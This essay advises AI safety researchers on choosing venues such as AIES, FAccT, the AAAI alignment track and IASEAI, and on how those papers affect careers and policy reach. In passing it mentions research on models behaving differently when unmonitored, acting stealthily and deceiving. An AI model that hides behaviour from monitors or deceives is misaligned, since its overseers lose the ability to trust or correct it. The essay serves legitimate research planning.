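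Some ethics researchers think both conferences are already too abstract. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read four years of AIES and FAccT papers for *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) and found that most covered AI's effects on marginalised groups only shallowly. They asked for more work on concrete cases. A reviewer at either conference who agrees with them may be impatient with a paper about harms that haven't happened yet.

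### The dispute over ethics and safety

In the abstract for her 2025 AIES keynote, published on the conference's website, Ruttkamp-Bloem explains where some of this resistance comes from. She divides the recent history of AI ethics into phases. Until about 2020, organisations produced many documents of abstract principles, with little on how to act on them. Around 2021, people realised that most of these documents had achieved almost nothing, and the field turned to technical methods for putting principles into practice. She thinks this turn led to the change that worries her, from ethics to safety and from harm to risk.

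Her reason is the "AI power paradox", which the abstract doesn't explain. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman used the phrase in 2023 to describe AI developing too fast for governments to control, with power passing to technology companies. If she means the same thing, her concern may be that companies find it easier to manage "risks" they have defined themselves than to answer for harm. She wants AI practitioners and policymakers to ask what would let societies thrive with AI and withstand its harms, instead of concentrating on regulating the technology.

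Safety researchers have a good reply to part of this. If a harm could be enormous and irreversible, people have to deal with it before it happens. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* takes up the related objection that speculation about future AI feeds hype and draws attention from present harms. It defends looking ahead, but only as far as current knowledge of AI and society allows a reasonable understanding of what might happen. Many safety researchers would want a broader defence, and the essay leaves open whether truly transformative AI falls within that limit.

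In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, on whether existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't settle whether safety research takes money or researchers from ethics research.

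Safety researchers also have complaints. One, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Relations can be worse than these arguments suggest. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were near synonyms until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

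Other safety researchers have been more conciliatory. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger said that the ethics community had a lot of expertise relevant to governance, and that as far as he could tell nobody in his own community understood it very well. An author who wants to reach the AIES audience would do well to acknowledge that expertise by citing relevant ethics work.

### Does safety have a conference of its own?

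Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. This appears to be true, though two peer-reviewed outlets now come close.

One alternative to AIES is the special track on alignment at AAAI's main conference, which had its own issue of the AAAI proceedings in 2025. For the 2026 meeting, AAAI (2025) included the control of superintelligence among the track's topics. In its call for 2027, AAAI (2026) replaced this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and asked how anyone would notice that oversight of such systems was failing.

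Reviewers for the alignment track judge whether a paper addresses a central problem in alignment and engages with earlier alignment research. An author there doesn't have to spend a page explaining why scalable oversight matters, though that might be wise at AIES. Authors can also respond to their reviewers, but the main text is limited to seven pages. The drawback is the conference's size. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions to the 2026 main track alone and recruited more than 28,000 committee members (AAAI, 2026). It published no separate figures for the alignment track, so the acceptance rate there may differ from the main track's.

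The other is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2024. Its second conference, in Paris in February 2026, was the first to produce peer-reviewed proceedings. IASEAI (2026) received 300 submissions and accepted 92, or 31%, almost exactly the rate at AIES. Review was double-anonymous, and authors could respond. They could also choose between archival and non-archival publication, and chose non-archival for 35 papers. Kasirzadeh was one of the three editors.

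The IASEAI proceedings include the kind of paper that the 2025 AIES programme lacked. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Mary Phuong and colleagues test whether frontier models can act stealthily and understand their own situation. The proceedings also include Roytburg and Miller's study. But like AIES, IASEAI also accepts papers on subjects other than safety, such as one in the same volume on predicting foot complications in diabetic patients.

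A paper on superintelligence treaties fits IASEAI better than AIES. But IASEAI has published only one volume so far, and its papers appeared on 15 July, nearly five months after the meeting. AIES publishes its proceedings before its conference opens.

### Where three papers might go first

Suppose that a research group has three pieces of work: a governance proposal, an alignment experiment and an early conceptual argument.

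The governance proposal is to inspect data centres to check that nobody is training a banned model. It depends on technical details, so specialists should see it before lawyers do, and a workshop is a good place to start. Soder and Wei complain in their proposal for the *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field has no consistent venue of its own. The workshop took place at ICML in 2026 and included six papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one on whether training spread across many sites would defeat controls on computing power. After the workshop, the group could send a longer version of its proposal to AIES or IASEAI. If the proposal is mainly legal, it can go straight to AIES as a non-archival paper and later to a law journal.

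The alignment experiment tests whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. The group should post a preprint immediately, because results about particular models become outdated quickly, and present the work at a workshop. For the archival version, the AAAI alignment track is a better first choice than AIES if the main contribution is a new method. AIES is more attractive if the experiment has a clear lesson for an institution, such as a regulator that relies on companies' own tests.

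The conceptual argument, that a common definition of "loss of control" is confused, belongs on a forum first. If it has an obvious hole, a commenter may find it within days, and the group will have lost little. If it survives, the group can write it up as a short workshop paper. According to the AI for Peace Workshop, every workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine-learning conference, has to take short papers of about three to five pages. A full version could then go to AIES as a non-archival paper, and after that to a philosophy journal.

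Conference dates limit these combinations. In 2026 the ICML workshops met in July, seven weeks after the AIES deadline of 21 May, so their comments came too late for that year's AIES but in time for the AAAI deadline on 21 August and the FAccT deadline on 3 November. Workshops at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference held each December, fit AIES better because authors have about five months to revise before its deadline.

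A group whose paper is rejected also has time to submit it elsewhere. AIES announced its decisions on 16 July 2026, five weeks before papers were due for the AAAI alignment track. FAccT will announce its final decisions for 2027 on 23 March, about two months before the AIES deadline if that falls at the same time of year as in 2026. The group can't submit the same archival paper to two of these conferences at once, but it can keep a preprint online throughout.

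## What an AIES paper does for credibility and careers

The value of an AIES paper on a CV depends on the reader. A computer science department may check the conference against a list of approved venues, while a safety organisation may have read the preprint months earlier and not care where it was published.

### Computer science departments

Berger's *CSRankings* ranks computer science departments by how much their professors publish at a small set of selective conferences. As of July 2026, it counts NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI's main conference, but it has no area for AI ethics and counts neither AIES nor FAccT.

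CSRankings is unlikely to add AIES soon. According to its *FAQ Computer Science Rankings*, a new area needs papers from at least 50 major American research universities in its top conferences over ten years, and all the listed conferences must be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact. AIES gets a small fraction of the submissions that AAAI's main conference gets. Papers shorter than six pages earn no credit, so AIES's extended abstracts wouldn't count even if the conference were added.

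CSRankings ranks departments, but a department that wants to rise has a reason to hire people who publish at the conferences the ranking counts. Other institutions have borrowed its list. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, used a version of it in *Where are companies publishing AI papers* to count companies' papers from 2015 to 2020. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) marks the CSRankings conferences with asterisks. The university's own list is longer, with 36 AI conferences, including the British Machine Vision Conference, but it also omits AIES and FAccT. Other departments' lists may include them.

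Many universities outside the United States use ICORE, which grades computing conferences and began in Australasia. Its founders signed an agreement with Spanish and Italian computing societies in December 2023, according to GII-GRIN-SCIE. An A means a conference is excellent, a B means it is good to very good, and an A* means it is an A conference that is also a flagship, such as NeurIPS or ICML. CORE, the Australasian body behind ICORE, bases the grades on citation rates, submission and acceptance rates, and the organisers' research records.

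A conference's ICORE rank can also depend on whether its organisers submit documentation. In the 2026 round, the organisers of six conferences due for compulsory review submitted nothing, and ICORE moved four of them from A to B on limited data. Documentation doesn't guarantee that a conference keeps its rank, since ICORE gave the main symposium on formal methods the same downgrade even though Formal Methods Europe had submitted extensive documentation.

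Srinivas (2026), in *Core Rankings 2026*, told fellow users of the proof-checking language Lean that such grades influence young researchers' careers, travel money and grant applications. Gigante (2026), in *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community*, also wrote that a conference's rank can have large consequences for careers. Both were reacting to downgrades in their own fields and were not writing about AIES. An author whose university uses ICORE may want to check AIES's current grade in the public database before submitting, since grades change between rounds.

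Citation counts are a third measure. A conference's h5-index on Google Scholar is the largest number h such that h of its papers from the last five complete years have at least h citations each. The July 2025 version covers papers from 2020 to 2024. An undated list by Paper Copilot gives h5-indexes of 337 for NeurIPS, 304 for ICLR, 268 for ICML and 220 for AAAI. It doesn't include AIES or FAccT.

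The h5-index favours large conferences. AIES accepted 474 papers from 2020 to 2024, while NeurIPS accepts several times that many in a single year. To match NeurIPS's h5-index of 337, AIES would need 337 of its papers, or 71%, to have at least 337 citations each. A low h5-index would therefore be a poor measure of how often people cite a typical AIES paper.

Some universities publicise their AIES papers, including Aalto University, in *Aalto computer scientists in AIES 2024*, and TUM. The UT Austin School of Information goes further for FAccT, calling it "the leading interdisciplinary venue" for research on the social effects of algorithms. News items are weak evidence of what a hiring committee would do, but an AIES paper will probably get more recognition from an information school than from a department that follows CSRankings.

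### Law and philosophy departments

None of these measures would help a philosopher or lawyer much. CSRankings includes only professors who can supervise a computer science PhD on their own, ICORE grades only computing conferences, and Google Scholar's metrics cover conference papers only in engineering and computer science. A law professor on a hiring committee also has no reason to know whether an h5-index of 50 is good.

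Even within one country, citation numbers should be compared within a field. *Benchmarks for Australian Law Researchers' H-Index and Citation Count Bibliometrics* (Tranter and Peters, 2025) provides separate benchmarks for law. Some scholars would rather not use the numbers at all. When the University of California, Merced, was choosing metrics to help allocate new posts among departments, Hicks (2025), in *Concerns with bibliometrics in resource allocation decisions*, advised a dean that publication and citation counts weren't fit for the purpose.

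A philosopher or lawyer who takes the non-archival option can get comments and contacts from AIES and rely mainly on the later journal article to strengthen their CV.

### Why authors' later jobs prove little

Comparing where AIES authors and other researchers work now would confuse the effect of an AIES paper with the effect of the qualities that got it accepted.

An AIES paper could appear to help PhD students get academic posts even if it had no effect. Suppose that half of strong students get a post, a fifth of the others do, and an AIES paper changes neither rate. If strong students make up 60% of AIES authors but 20% of everyone else, 38% of AIES authors will get posts, compared with 26% of the rest. Differences in supervision or travel funding could create the same false impression.

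A fairer test would compare authors whose papers were narrowly accepted with authors whose papers were narrowly rejected. That needs the reviewers' scores, which AIES doesn't publish. Many of the rejected authors would have published the same paper elsewhere, so the test would measure how much better AIES is than the next conference, which may be more useful for an author to know.

### Policy institutions

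Government bodies use AIES papers, but they don't always find them through the conference. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. Its references include Feffer and colleagues' paper on red-teaming, which won the AIES best paper award that October. NIST cited the preprint, which had been online since January.

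It may also have helped that the authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where NIST announced funding for a joint centre on AI measurement in September 2024. The subject was timely, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked NIST for guidelines on red-teaming. The AIES award came too late to affect the July guide, but it may have brought the paper other readers since.

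In their 2020 AIES paper, Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues drew on it in a long 2023 report on the risks and benefits of releasing the weights of highly capable models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had founded, published the report. The centre's staff would have known his work without AIES, and he and Shevlane had put the paper online before the 2020 meeting.

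Two cases can't show what usually happens, and both involve authors at well-known institutions. A conference may matter more to authors who are unknown in government. One former consultant, who prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies, has said that the searches for these summaries almost always left out work that Google Scholar and the publication archives did not index. If that is typical, such searches are more likely to miss a forum post, but posting a preprint solves most of the problem without a conference.

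### Safety organisations and AI companies

Researchers at large AI companies know AIES well. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, a study of who published at AIES and FAccT from 2018 to 2020, ranked Google first among institutions, IBM third and Microsoft seventh. Only eight authorships came from China, which accounted for 19% of authorships at mainstream computer science conferences. The figures are old, but AIES may be a poor way to reach Chinese researchers with a paper on international agreements.

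AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists Google as a gold sponsor and IBM as a silver one. According to AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, those levels cost $20,000 and $10,000, and a gold sponsor gets a table where it can promote itself. An author looking for a job could benefit from talking to the people at the table, but $20,000 is trivial for Google, so the sponsorship doesn't show that its recruiters value AIES papers.

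Some safety organisations think the conference is worth submitting to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, co-authored the 2025 goal drift paper. For hiring, though, the work itself may matter more than where it appeared. Anthropic has advised applicants to put independent research, an insightful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their CVs. An AIES paper and a good preprint are both evidence of independent research.

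### The student programme and the cost of attending

The student programme may do more for a beginner than a paper does. AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)* for 2026 invited all PhD students with relevant interests, whether or not they had submitted a paper to the main conference. Accepted students gave a short talk, presented a poster and received mentoring from senior scholars. They also got free registration and a travel stipend that depended on their needs and the money available. The deadline was 21 May, the same as for full papers, but students heard back on 29 June, more than two weeks before authors did.

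AIES's *Submission Packet Instructions*, which still carry the 2025 dates, require student applicants to send a CV, a personal statement and a two-page abstract written by the student alone. Those who want funding must also send an itemised travel budget, and AIES helps only students who lack enough funding from elsewhere. Students may publish the abstract in the proceedings, and dblp's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES)* lists the 2024 abstracts as a separate volume. A student should label the publication as an abstract on a CV, because a committee could otherwise mistake it for a full paper.

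In AI Matters' *Conference Reports* (2025), the organisers mention individual meetings and lunches with mentors at the 2024 conference and "very positive reactions" from students. This is their own account, but an hour with a senior scholar in the right field is plainly useful to someone who will soon need references. Only PhD students can apply to the programme, which is an important gap for safety research because many people enter the field through fellowships or independent work.

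Everyone else has to cover the registration fee. For the 2026 meeting, AIES charged AAAI and ACM members $400 if they registered by 14 September and $450 afterwards. Non-members paid $50 more, and students paid between $250 and $305. AIES listed the early member rate for 2025 as $350. These fees are modest for the field, since AAAI charged members between $750 and $1,250 for its 2026 main conference.

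Travel usually costs more than registration. AIES told student applicants in 2025 to allow $500 for room and board in Madrid, so a member paying the 2026 early rate can expect to spend about $900 before airfare. A sole author can't use the cheaper virtual rate because they have to present in person.

Even authors with travel funding may not get a visa in time. AIES warned that a visa for Sweden could take 45 days or longer, and it issued invitation letters only to people who had already paid. Authors had 88 days between the decisions and the opening of the 2026 meeting, which was enough if the consulate had a free appointment. Anyone likely to need a visa would be safer with a co-author who could present instead.

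### Should safety researchers publish academically at all?

In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger recalled urging safety researchers outside universities to write for machine-learning conferences. They replied that they could already talk to everyone they needed to reach. He thought they were overlooking people they had never met, some of whom had useful expertise. He suggested that funders should require work that outsiders could follow.

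A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong disagreed, calling the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter added that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the comments on a post. This is one person's experience, but the complaint about delay is fair because AIES authors wait nearly five months for publication.

Preprints weaken the objection, but not for every kind of paper. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting position papers and review articles unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It said workshop review would generally not be enough. Acceptance at AIES can therefore help a conceptual or governance paper get onto arXiv. In the meantime, its author can post it on SSRN or a forum.

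The work of writing is harder to avoid. Two researchers who turned a forum post about agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) into a paper estimated that it took roughly 110 to 150 extra hours. They thought some of the work was worthwhile, such as adding citations and figures, but that the time spent on margins and a more scholarly style was wasted. A paper on types of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim at it, took about 100 hours to convert from a post. It had nearly 60 citations by 2022, and one of its authors thought the exposure was well worth the effort. People tend to mention successful papers, so the average return is probably lower.

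The strongest reason to choose AIES is criticism from people outside the author's field. A lawyer can spot a hole in a proposed treaty that a forum of programmers would miss. But this mix of disciplines also makes reviews uneven. FAccT (2025) described fair and coherent reviewing across disciplines as a continuing challenge, and AIES draws on a similar range of fields. For a technical paper, such as one on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, comments from five specialists may be more useful than three reviews from people who have never trained a model. Those specialists are easier to find at a workshop, so a workshop may be the better choice unless the author wants a university job, since hiring committees usually ask for peer-reviewed papers.
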